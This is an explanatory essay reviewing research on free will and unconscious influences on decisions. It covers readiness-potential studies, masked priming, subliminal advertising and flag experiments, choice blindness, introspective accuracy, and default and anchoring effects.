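Libet's participants chose only when to move. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues had people choose both when to press a button and whether to press the left or right one, while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. The researchers trained a computer program to recognise patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses, then tested it on recordings not used in training. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and in the parietal cortex, further back, carried information about the choice up to ten seconds before people were aware of making it. Activity in a movement area predicted the timing of the press up to five seconds ahead.

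Ten seconds is much longer than Libet's gap, but the predictions were weak. Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, describe them as statistically significant but only slightly better than chance. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, Aaron Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz illustrate the problem with a predictor that is right 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin. The predictor might be picking up a leaning towards one button, such as a habit of switching sides after pressing the same button twice. By Georgiev's formula, a choice with odds of 60 to 40 still has 0.97 bits of openness, against 1 bit for an even choice.

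A low score could also mean that the brain had already made the choice but the scanner was too crude for the program to predict it well. A weak prediction can't show that this happened. In a press release on the German science news service idw, the researchers warned that their study did not conclusively rule out free will. They did not know where in the brain the final decision was made, or whether people could still reverse a decision that these areas had prepared.

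Recordings from single neurons give much better predictions. In a 2011 study described by Lavazza, Fried and colleagues recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 people who were moving a finger at will. Over the 1.5 seconds before the moment people said they had decided, more and more neurons changed their firing rate. From 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, the researchers could predict a decision 700 milliseconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. The predictions worked on individual trials, so the activity before a movement isn't just a product of averaging. But the researchers were predicting only that a movement was coming, and the participants had no particular reason to move at one time instead of another.

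### How averaging can create a build-up

Fried and colleagues modelled the decision as the moment when firing rates cross a threshold. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, used the same idea to explain the readiness potential. In their model, a level of activity drifts up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Over each short interval Δt, the level x changes by

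(I − kx)Δt + random noise

Here I is a weak, constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is the rate at which the level x leaks away. The push alone would raise the level only to x = I/k, where the push and the leak balance. When the push is weak, that plateau is below the threshold, so the person moves when a random fluctuation raises the level to the threshold.

A simpler version, without the push or the leak, shows how this can look like an early decision. At each moment the level rises or falls by 1 with equal probability, and the person moves when it reaches 3. The table shows the last eight moments of four invented runs, aligned at the moment of movement.

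| Moments before movement | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Run B | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Run C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Run D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The average is flat until four moments before the movement and then climbs steadily, although nothing special happened at that point in any of the runs. The climb appears because we lined the runs up at the point where they reach 3, and any run that reaches 3 must have been at 2 one moment earlier and at 1 the moment before that. In run C, the level had already reached 2 twice and dropped back, and each time the next step had only a one in two chance of producing a movement. If we averaged the same activity around moments chosen at random, the ups and downs would tend to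 cancel out.

Libet and colleagues considered a similar model in 1983, but argued that something must still start the drift towards the threshold when the readiness potential begins. In Schurger's model nothing has to start the drift, because the apparent beginning is a result of averaging. The decision comes when brain activity crosses the threshold, which may be close to when people report the urge.

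The model also yielded a new prediction that people should respond faster to a sudden signal when their drifting level already happens to be high. Schurger and colleagues interrupted people at unpredictable times and found that fast responses followed a slow voltage shift that began well before the interruption. The participants couldn't have been preparing for a signal they didn't know was coming. Wittmann and colleagues add that in single trials the voltage shifts in the usual negative direction before only about two thirds of movements, and in the opposite direction before the rest. This is hard to explain if the negative shift is the brain's decision to move.

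### Choices with something at stake

If noise settles a choice only when reasons don't, the readiness potential should shrink or disappear when people care about the outcome. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this with donations to charity. Participants rated 50 causes, then saw them in pairs and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In deliberate trials, the cause they chose would get $1,000, while in arbitrary trials each cause would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

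| | Deliberate | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 seconds | 0.99 seconds |
| Choices that matched earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| Participants whose voltage clearly sloped downwards before the press | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices, but the researchers could not distinguish the signal from zero before the deliberate ones. The difference remained when they compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, so response time probably doesn't explain it. The signal that shows which hand the brain is preparing to move was the same in both conditions, so participants prepared to move in both.

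The study was small, and some of its statistical tests could not distinguish a missing readiness potential from a very weak one, so Maoz and colleagues conclude that it was absent or at least much weaker. They also didn't ask people when they became aware of deciding, so they have not shown that deliberate choices are conscious from the start. Some brain activity must lead up to a deliberate choice, and part of it may well be unconscious. But they have shown that we can't assume Libet's result applies to choices people make for reasons.

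Their version of Schurger's model suggests why. When they fitted it to the easy deliberate choices, the preferred charity received a push of 0.23 and the other 0.06. In the easy arbitrary choices, the pushes were nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise was almost three times as strong. In the model, people's values determine the easy deliberate choices, while random fluctuations largely determine the easy arbitrary ones.

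### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential is. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they wanted. In some trials a tone sounded first, and the students had to stop and say whether they had already been preparing to press. Some earlier studies had found a readiness potential before such tones when people answered yes, which suggested that it reflects a conscious intention.

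Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz found no such link. The build-up appeared only before tones that came too late for the student to stop. When they mixed these trials with the "yes" trials, a build-up seemed to come before the "yes" answers too, which may explain the earlier findings. They conclude that the early readiness potential doesn't mark the start of a conscious intention. Their analysis left out four students who showed no visible readiness potential.

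They also acknowledge a rival to Schurger's model. In this rival, activity rises in a straight line, at a speed that varies randomly between trials, until it triggers a movement. It can also reproduce the shape of the readiness potential and how long people wait before moving. Which model is right matters for neuroscience, but both count against the older interpretation, because the start of the rise doesn't mark a decision in either one.

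Some researchers still treat free will as an illusion. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (Kansala, Cicek and colleagues, 2026) compares people to pigeons that B. F. Skinner studied in the 1940s. Skinner fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and each bird began to repeat whatever it had been doing just before the food arrived. Kansala and colleagues think that people similarly learn to treat their intentions as the causes of their movements because the intentions come just before the movements. In their view, earlier brain activity causes both the intention and the movement, as an electrical discharge causes both the flash of lightning and the thunder that follows.

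Kansala and colleagues also cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of one side of the brain influenced whether people moved a left or a right finger, although people still felt they chose freely. This is good evidence that feeling free can't tell us what caused a choice, but it doesn't show that intentions never cause anything. For that claim, they rely on the results of Libet and Soon, and therefore assume that the early activity is a decision. They openly assume determinism. Their theory explains why people would feel free if they were not, but leaves open whether they are free.

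*The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's participants consciously intended to move their fingers before any readiness potential began, since they had agreed to do so. Only their awareness of the exact moment came late. In Schurger's model, too, the constant push comes from that agreement, and without it the level might rarely reach the threshold.

### How well did the participants respond to reasons?

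Schleim (2026), in *Free will beyond confusion*, argues that researchers should ask how far people can consciously control what they do, since this is what matters in court and in everyday life. Schleim cites a 2016 experiment in which people could cancel a movement in response to a stop signal until about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. This is as close as these experiments come to testing reactivity, because the signal gave people a reason not to move, and they could act on it well after the readiness potential usually begins.

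After that point they could no longer stop, which may leave little time for Libet's veto if the urge becomes conscious only 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement. The comparison isn't exact, because people need part of that time to notice an external signal. In any case, every quick action has a last moment when the person can stop it. A goalkeeper who has begun to dive can't stop herself, but we don't usually think this makes her decision to dive unfree.

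The other results mostly concern when a decision becomes conscious, and they come largely from tasks that give people nothing to weigh. Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2026), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, note that neither Libet's participants nor Soon's had to consider reasons for one option over another. One moment to flex a wrist is as good as any other. The experiments therefore can't show how many reasons a person would recognise or act on, so they can't show whether an addict who takes a drug is less free than someone who drinks coffee out of habit.

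In 1999 Libet suggested that his findings might apply to all voluntary acts, because even a long deliberation has to end in a final process that starts the movement. Suppose this is true of Nora. She thinks about class sizes, decides to vote for Marsh, and then an unconscious process determines when her pen touches the paper. She would have cast the same vote half a second earlier or later. Anyone who praises or blames her will do so for choosing Marsh, which she did before that process began.

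The findings matter more to libertarians who, like Balaguer, measure the freedom of a torn decision by its openness. If brain activity like that found by Soon and colleagues shifted the odds of a torn decision to 60 to 40, the decision would be slightly less free by this measure. But their participants were probably not torn, because they had no reason to care which button they pressed. The harder donation choices in the study by Maoz and colleagues, between causes that people had rated similarly, are a closer match. No clear readiness potential came before those choices, but other activity that the researchers didn't measure could still have influenced them.

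## Can something a person never consciously saw change what they choose?

Libet and Soon looked for signs in the brain that a decision had begun before the person was aware of it. Other researchers flash a picture or a word too briefly for anyone to consciously see it and check whether it changes what people choose. Because they pick the item at random, they can measure its effect directly, but it is much harder to show that nobody saw it.

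### How masked priming works

Researchers usually test this with masked priming. A picture or word, called the prime, appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. Another pattern, the mask, appears in the same place just before the prime, just after it, or both, and interrupts the brain's processing of the prime. Most people then report seeing only the mask.

Dai, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing free choice masked priming via switch trials during repeated practice*, hid arrows from people who were pressing one of two keys. An arrow pointing up or down appeared for 17 milliseconds, and 33 milliseconds later a larger arrow masked it. On half of the trials the larger arrow pointed one way and participants had to press the matching key. On the other half it pointed both ways and they could press either key. These free presses matched the hidden arrow's direction 59% of the time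 in the first practice session and 64% in the fourth, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the hidden arrow had no effect.

Hidden arrows don't always have this effect. According to Dai and colleagues, Schlaghecken and Eimer had earlier found that masked primes biased free choices only when the free trials were mixed with trials that dictated the key. Kiesel and colleagues found that arrows and positions biased free choices, while squares and diamonds had little effect. Primes therefore seem to trigger a link the person is already using between a picture and a key. But that can't be the whole explanation, because when nine trials in ten dictated the key, which should have strengthened the link, only 50% to 55% of free presses matched the hidden arrow. Dai and colleagues think that switching between the two kinds of trial matters more, but they had only 15 people in each group.

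### How can researchers tell that nobody saw it?

The simplest way to test whether people consciously saw something is to ask them. But people differ in how sure they want to be before they say they saw something. One person who glimpses a blur with a tall first letter will report a word, and another who glimpses the same blur will say there was nothing there.

A forced-choice test avoids this problem by making everyone guess. After the main task, Dai and colleagues told participants about the hidden arrows and asked them on each trial whether the arrow had pointed left, right or both ways. They were right 33.2% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The two kinds of test can disagree. *Behavior in Oblivion* explains that people can do better than chance in a forced choice even on trials where they claim to have seen nothing.

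After every choice, researchers can also ask people to rate how clearly they saw the prime. These ratings can reveal occasional glimpses that an average would obscure. But they still depend on people's own standards for "seeing", and they draw attention to the prime, which the researchers are trying to hide.

A weak test of awareness can make a partly seen prime look unconscious. Suppose Tom glimpses a hidden arrow on 16 trials out of 100, follows it on those, and chooses at random on the other 84. About 58 of his choices will match the arrow (16 + 42), and a researcher who believes he saw nothing will attribute the whole effect to unconscious influence. Tom should also score about 58% on a forced-choice test of which way the arrow pointed. But if that test has only 60 trials, someone guessing will often score 6 or 7 percentage points above or below 50%, so Tom's score won't stand out.

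Some researchers leave out everyone who does well on the awareness test. This doesn't solve the problem, because some of the people who remain will have seen as much as Tom and guessed badly. A test can also count someone as having seen a word when he saw only part of it. If Tom knows that the hidden word is either "clever" or "stupid", he can pick the right one after seeing a single letter, though he might truthfully say that he couldn't read the word. Mudrik and colleagues add that some researchers did not measure awareness on each trial, or measured it in different people from those whose choices they studied.

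### Simple and complex decisions

In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) tested how complicated a decision can be before a hidden word, or prime, stops affecting it. Earlier researchers had hidden their primes in different ways, so when a prime had no effect, the cause might have been the method rather than the difficulty of the decision. This time the masks were the same throughout. Forty Polish speakers each made 60 decisions, 20 at each of three levels of complexity. A hidden word appeared for an average of about 32 milliseconds between two masks, which were strings of random capital letters. The researchers shortened the display for anyone who seemed able to see the words in practice runs.

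At the simple level, participants read that they were about to learn whether Edward was clever or stupid. They then saw the sentence "Edward is…", which ended in the hidden word, and said whether they would advise a friend to hire him. At the intermediate level, they also needed a visible fact. For example, they read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist, and the hidden word showed whether John was a physicist or an accountant. At the complex level, Mary wanted someone with a science degree, so participants also had to infer that a physicist would have one.

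| Decision | Correct answers | Extra correct answers per 100, compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 57.9% | 8 |
| Intermediate | 54.2% | 4 |
| Complex | 52.3% | 2 (too few to distinguish from chance) |

These effects are small. Someone guessing would average 10 correct out of the 20 simple decisions, and the participants averaged between 11 and 12. If the hidden word determined some decisions and people guessed the rest, 58% accuracy means it determined about 16% of them. When the last word was plainly visible, people were right 94% of the time.

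The evidence that the hidden words had an effect is strongest for the simple decisions. The results for those decisions were about 187 times more likely if the words had an effect than if they had none, compared with about 8 times for the intermediate decisions. The results for the complex decisions were about twice as likely if the words had no effect, but that evidence is too weak to show that they had none.

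It is less clear that accuracy fell steadily as decisions became more complex. A direct comparison favoured no difference in accuracy between the intermediate and complex decisions. The simple decisions also differed in more than complexity, because they used words that were good or bad in themselves and came without a story. So Remiszewski and colleagues don't claim to have found where unconscious influence stops.

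The awareness test was better than most. Participants saw sentences masked in the same way and judged whether the last item was a real word or an invented one. They knew both possible endings in advance, so a glimpse of one letter would have helped, yet they scored only 51.1%. Glimpses are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result for simple decisions. The intermediate result is less secure because it is only three points above the awareness score, and with 40 people the margin of error on that gap is also roughly three points.

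The researchers decided against asking for ratings after each trial, partly because participants knew there were hidden words and might have claimed to see them. At the end, three people said they had read some. Only one of them wrote any down, and neither of the two words listed had appeared.

### Drinks, donations and votes

None of these choices mattered much to the people making them. They had little reason to care which key they pressed, and Edward was fictional. Advertisers and campaigners would want a hidden message to affect choices people care about.

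In 1957 the marketer James Vicary claimed to have increased sales of Coca-Cola and popcorn by flashing messages during films. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) point out in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* that the study was a hoax, but they found some truth in the idea. They flashed the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, and then asked people to choose between it and a brand of mineral water. The hidden name made people more likely to choose the tea only if they were already thirsty. It may simply have reminded them of one way to quench their thirst.

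Even this limited effect has not held up well. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* found hints of it in an experiment with 230 people, some of them made thirsty. A second experiment, with 146 people who were all as thirsty as possible, should have shown the effect clearly if it were real, but it found none. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* reports that people exposed to the hidden brand name in an online experiment wanted the drink more. The effect was small, with a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The researchers could not control how long the name stayed on each participant's screen, and they checked awareness only by asking people afterwards.

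Mudrik and colleagues cite an experiment in which hidden words about helping others increased donations, but only among people already inclined to be generous. As with thirst, the prime seems to have added to an existing motive.

Ran Hassin, Melissa Ferguson and two colleagues reported in *Subliminal exposure to national flags affects political thought and behavior* (2007) that a subliminal image of the Israeli flag changed people's political views and how they voted. National Geographic's *Subliminal flag shifts political views and voting choices* gives the figures. In the first experiment, 53 people answered questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict on a nine-point scale. After a scrambled flag, strong nationalists averaged about 6 and the others about 2.5. After a real flag, shown for 16 milliseconds, both groups averaged about 4. In a later experiment with 101 voters, those exposed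 to the real flag said they were more likely to vote for centrist candidates, and reported after the election that they had done so.

A two-point shift on a nine-point scale is very large for such a brief flash. The 53 people were divided into four groups of only about 13 each, and estimates from groups this small are often too high.

In *Subliminal Flag Exposure Affects Voting by Enhancing Self-Stereotyping*, Castano, Nicoletti and Sacchi (2023) subliminally showed 166 people an Italian flag around the 2013 election. The flag moved people towards the centre if politics mattered little to their sense of who they were, and about as far to the left if it mattered a lot. The researchers had predicted a difference between these groups, but they measured how much politics mattered to people after showing them the flag, which could have affected the answers. The sample also leaned left. The result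 doesn't simply replicate the Israeli one, because the flag moved some people towards the centre and others away from it.

In *Has the Effect of the American Flag on Political Attitudes Declined*, Carter, Pandey and colleagues (2020) combined all the published and unpublished studies from their own labs on how the flag affects political attitudes, with 9,656 participants. The flag shifted attitudes, in line with the results they had published in 2011, but the effect declined over time. They suggest that the flag's meaning may have changed with events, but accept that false positives are also a plausible explanation.

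People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An early study reported the same effect for numbers people could not consciously see. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two large attempts by Röseler and colleagues to repeat that result, both of which failed.

### The critique by Newell and Shanks

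In 2014 the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks published a critical review of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions. They argued that researchers had not convincingly shown that people relied on unconscious processes or were unaware of the crucial stimulus. They also set standards for tests of awareness. A test should cover the information that actually affects the choice, and people should take it during the choice or very soon after. It should give them as good a chance of showing what they know as the main task does, and their answers shouldn't depend on what they think the experimenter wants to hear.

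By these standards the Red Bull experiment is weak, because the researchers asked about the hidden name only once, at the end. Dai and colleagues did better by testing awareness with the same displays they used in the main task. Remiszewski and colleagues used similar displays but asked a different question, whether the item was a word, reasoning that people can't consciously read a word's meaning without recognising it as a word.

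In replies published alongside the review, Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers agreed that the field needs better tests of consciousness, but considered scepticism about unconscious processes unwarranted. Matthew Finkbeiner and Max Coltheart thought Newell and Shanks were dismissing subliminal perception because of problems researchers already knew about.

The masked-arrow experiments provide some support for these replies. If people were following arrows they had partly seen, the effect should have grown as the arrows became easier to see. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, practice strengthened the effect for one group, but nobody got better at identifying the arrows. Across all 60 participants, changes in the effect were almost unrelated to changes in how well people identified the arrows (a correlation of 0.05). But each awareness test had only 60 trials, so the scores could have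 been too noisy to show a real relationship.

The dispute is partly about what a forced-choice test measures. If a hidden arrow can bias a free key press, it can presumably bias a guess about which way the arrow pointed. Someone who guesses slightly better than chance might therefore have seen the arrow faintly, as a sceptic would say, or been influenced by it without seeing it. Researchers who count everyone like this as aware will miss some real unconscious effects, while those who rely on what people report will accept some false ones. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people report seeing nothing and guess at chance, but their choices still shift. Most of these experiments involve simple responses.

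### How long the effects last and how far they reach

Mudrik and colleagues describe the effects of hidden stimuli as small and typically short-lived. Remiszewski and colleagues showed people each question in advance so that they could answer at once, because earlier work suggested that slower responses weaken the effect. The flag studies are the main exceptions. Castano and colleagues primed people a week before the election and found differences in the votes those people reported two weeks after it. They also describe an American experiment in which the effect was still there eight months later. Nobody has explained how a flash that can barely influence a choice a second later could have such a long effect, which is another reason to doubt the results.

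The effects are also easy to disrupt. *Momentary Conscious Pairing Eliminates Unconscious-Stimulus Influences on Task Selection* reports an experiment in which people who could not identify hidden shapes still chose the task previously paired with the shape 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a related experiment from the same series, where a visible cue told people which task to do, hidden shapes lost their influence after four trials in which people consciously saw a shape paired with a task. A warning can also prevent the influence. The British Psychological Society describes a study by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues in which 173 students chose between 7-Up and Nestea, some of them after a hidden brand name. Thirsty students were open to influence unless the researchers had warned them that a hidden message was coming and could affect their behaviour.

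A hidden stimulus can therefore influence a choice when a person has little reason to prefer one option over another, and it may sometimes strengthen a desire the person already has. In their 2022 review, Mudrik and colleagues found no evidence that a hidden stimulus had ever overcome a strongly held conviction.

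## How much do people miss about what shaped their choices?

Nora could see the order of the names on her ballot but didn't notice its effect on her vote. Psychologists study influences like this by asking people to explain their choices and comparing their answers with the causes found in experiments.

### Stockings, nightgowns and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one study, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Another 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone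 denied that it had mattered.

In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising related words doubled how often they gave answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Most students could still recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

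People also credit things that had no effect on them. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it had made the story more powerful, but students who never saw it reported the same emotional impact.

Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them. People expect a description of a messy crib to move a reader, but they don't expect an item's position on a table to affect whether someone chooses it. On this view, people are right about their reasons only when the real cause is a plausible one.

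The researchers also admit some weaknesses. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and something else may have mattered more to them. The researchers also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. And some of the denials must have been true, because about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-most pair even if position had no effect.

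The stocking study is often cited for three findings. It shows that position affected choices and gives reasonable evidence that people could not report this. It did not test the third, that the shoppers would have rejected position as a reason if they had believed it made a difference. They probably would have, since people don't expect stockings further to the right to be better, but this is less clear for other influences.

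### The card swap

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could not show that any particular shopper's explanation was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to do this for individual participants in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*.

An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one he or she found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

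The 120 participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose and two faces that looked very different, they noticed no more than 27%. Across all conditions, the total was at most 26%, including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

People explained choices they had not made as readily as their real ones. Independent raters found the two kinds of explanation equally confident, detailed and emotional. People must have invented some of the explanations. For example, one person who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Other explanations fit only the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the photograph in front of the person showed a solemn woman.

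The experiment can't show that people also invent their ordinary explanations, a possibility Johansson and colleagues raise. A person who receives the wrong photograph has to explain a choice she didn't make, while a person who receives the right one may remember what she liked. The comments that fitted the original face suggest that at least some people did remember.

The effect extends beyond photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers sampled their choice again. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half.

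### Reversed opinions

Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate how far they agreed with 12 statements, for example that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper came off and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing new wording that reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it. Participants then read some of their answers aloud and explained them.

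Participants noticed about 47% of the reversals, including those they mentioned only afterwards, and 69% of them missed at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the view they had just rejected. People noticed more reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed 31% when they had marked the very end of the scale. Those who noticed assumed they had misread the statement or ticked the wrong box.

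In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tried to change people's votes in the weeks before the Swedish general election of 2010. Participants said which coalition they would vote for and rated 12 policies. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly covered the answers with a set that favoured the opposing coalition. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% accepted a total score that placed them on the opposing coalition's side.

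Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group. The researchers say that 48% were willing to consider changing sides. But that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment, and 6% who started undecided and then made up their minds. Another 10% switched from one coalition to the other, and 19% became undecided.

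The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar test run before the 2015 presidential election. In face-to-face interviews with 56 people, participants noticed 40% of the altered answers, and none who had named a candidate changed their mind. In an online version completed by more than 3,000 people, participants noticed 45%. About 5% changed their voting intention, but so did 3.9% of a control group whose answers were left unaltered, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Argentine voters were highly polarised, and some said that strong feelings ruled out voting for the other party.

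Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, report that false feedback can have lasting effects on opinions. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, though this shift may be only momentary. So it is much clearer that people can miss a change to their stated opinions than that missing it changes how they vote.

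### Did people really fail to notice?

In all these experiments, researchers counted a swap as missed if the participant didn't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. They ran the task on a computer with 64 participants and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the pairs involved.

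With colour photographs, people reported 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of the rest. Some had thought they had pressed the wrong key, and most of those who never mentioned a swap had assumed the false results were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened after swaps they did not report. Eight of the ten people who never mentioned a swap said they had knowingly made up reasons for the picture on the screen, so their explanations reflect politeness or obedience more than a lack of self-knowledge.

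The results for black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment, are weaker evidence against choice blindness. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, and they neither reported nor remembered 26% of all the swaps. Their claims to have noticed also call for some caution, because about half mentioned the swaps before the researchers explained them, but everyone who answered the question afterwards said they had noticed.

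Grassi and colleagues estimate that, across both experiments, people noticed about two thirds of the swaps they didn't report. That proportion may not apply to the card trick, where there was no key to press by mistake. But people sitting across a table from the experimenter have a different reason to keep quiet, since objecting means accusing him of something. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

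Social pressure can't be the whole explanation, because people also miss swaps when they are alone at a computer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two AI-written answers, then showed them the rejected answer as their choice. They objected to only 9% of 200 swaps. One participant who had preferred an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet. But some people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

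Choice blindness is probably real but less common than the early figures suggest. It is most likely when the options are unfamiliar, similar or unimportant to the person choosing.

### What people get right

People can also be good judges of their own reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine features, such as a home's size or the quality of its kitchen. The researchers worked out from these choices how much weight each person had given each feature, then compared those weights with the ones people said they had used.

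The two sets of weights matched closely. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films (1 is a perfect match). Many people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations for homes stayed above 0.7 without these people. Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and were paid for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the person who had made the choices. This suggests that people weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. People reported less accurately how they had combined the features, for example whether they had taken a shortcut.

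These results fit with the stocking study because Morris and colleagues asked about features that people had considered and that were plausible reasons for choosing, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about something no one would think of as a reason. Nora could probably say quite accurately how much class sizes mattered to her, but she would still miss the effect of the order of the names, since she never weighed it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related point that critics of introspection confuse the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared the fabrics without knowing what made her prefer the last pair.

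### Defaults

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. In 2003 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known study of its effects, on organ donation. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. The only difference between the groups was the default:

| What happened if the person changed nothing | Share who agreed to donate |
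|---|---|
| They would not be a donor | 42% |
| They would be a donor | 82% |
| No default, so they had to choose | 79% |

People who had to choose agreed to be donors almost as often as those who were donors by default. Making "not a donor" the default therefore seems to have discouraged many people who would have said yes if simply asked.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In Germany, where people had to sign up, 12% were registered as consenting, while in neighbouring Austria, where they had to object, 99.98% were. But the Austrian figure counts everyone who did nothing, including people who had never thought about it. Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the donation rate by about 16%.

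Whether a default undermines a person's control depends on how it works, and there are at least three possibilities.

People may take a default as a recommendation. If the state has made everyone a donor by default, a newcomer may conclude that informed people think donation is a good idea. That is a reason to donate, though not a decisive one, and someone who donates because of it is responding to reasons.

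Accepting a default also saves effort, which can be a good reason too if the decision matters little or the person trusts whoever set the default. In the online study, switching took one click, so physical effort can't explain a 40-point gap. But one's own death is unpleasant to think about, and some people may have accepted the default to avoid thinking about it.

The last possibility is inertia, in which a person keeps the existing arrangement just because it is there. Someone who has wanted to become a donor for ten years but never filled in the form hasn't judged that the form is too much trouble. Inertia is the clearest case of a default that bypasses a person's reasons.

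The online study can't separate these explanations, and participants weren't asked whether they had noticed the default's effect. Someone who accepts a default as good advice may be able to say so and stand by the choice. So even a very large default effect doesn't show that anyone was unaware of it or would reject it.

### Placement, anchors and the dispute over nudges

Defaults and placement are both nudges, changes in how options are presented that make one choice more likely without ruling out the others. The favored placement clearly varies with the setting. Mudrik and colleagues cite a study in which people were more likely to choose a snack bar from the middle of a display, while Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers preferred items on the right. Being listed first on a Californian ballot gains a candidate about one and a half percentage points.

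Some anchoring effects replicate better than others. The Many Labs project, published in 2014, repeated several classic experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Researchers told some participants that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet, then asked for its height. On this and three similar questions, the two groups' average answers differed by more than a standard deviation, a very large effect. But Mudrik and colleagues note that some anchoring effects were markedly smaller in replications, and that anchors work only when they seem informative. If so, people who follow an anchor may be treating it as a clue, which is reasonable when they don't know the answer.

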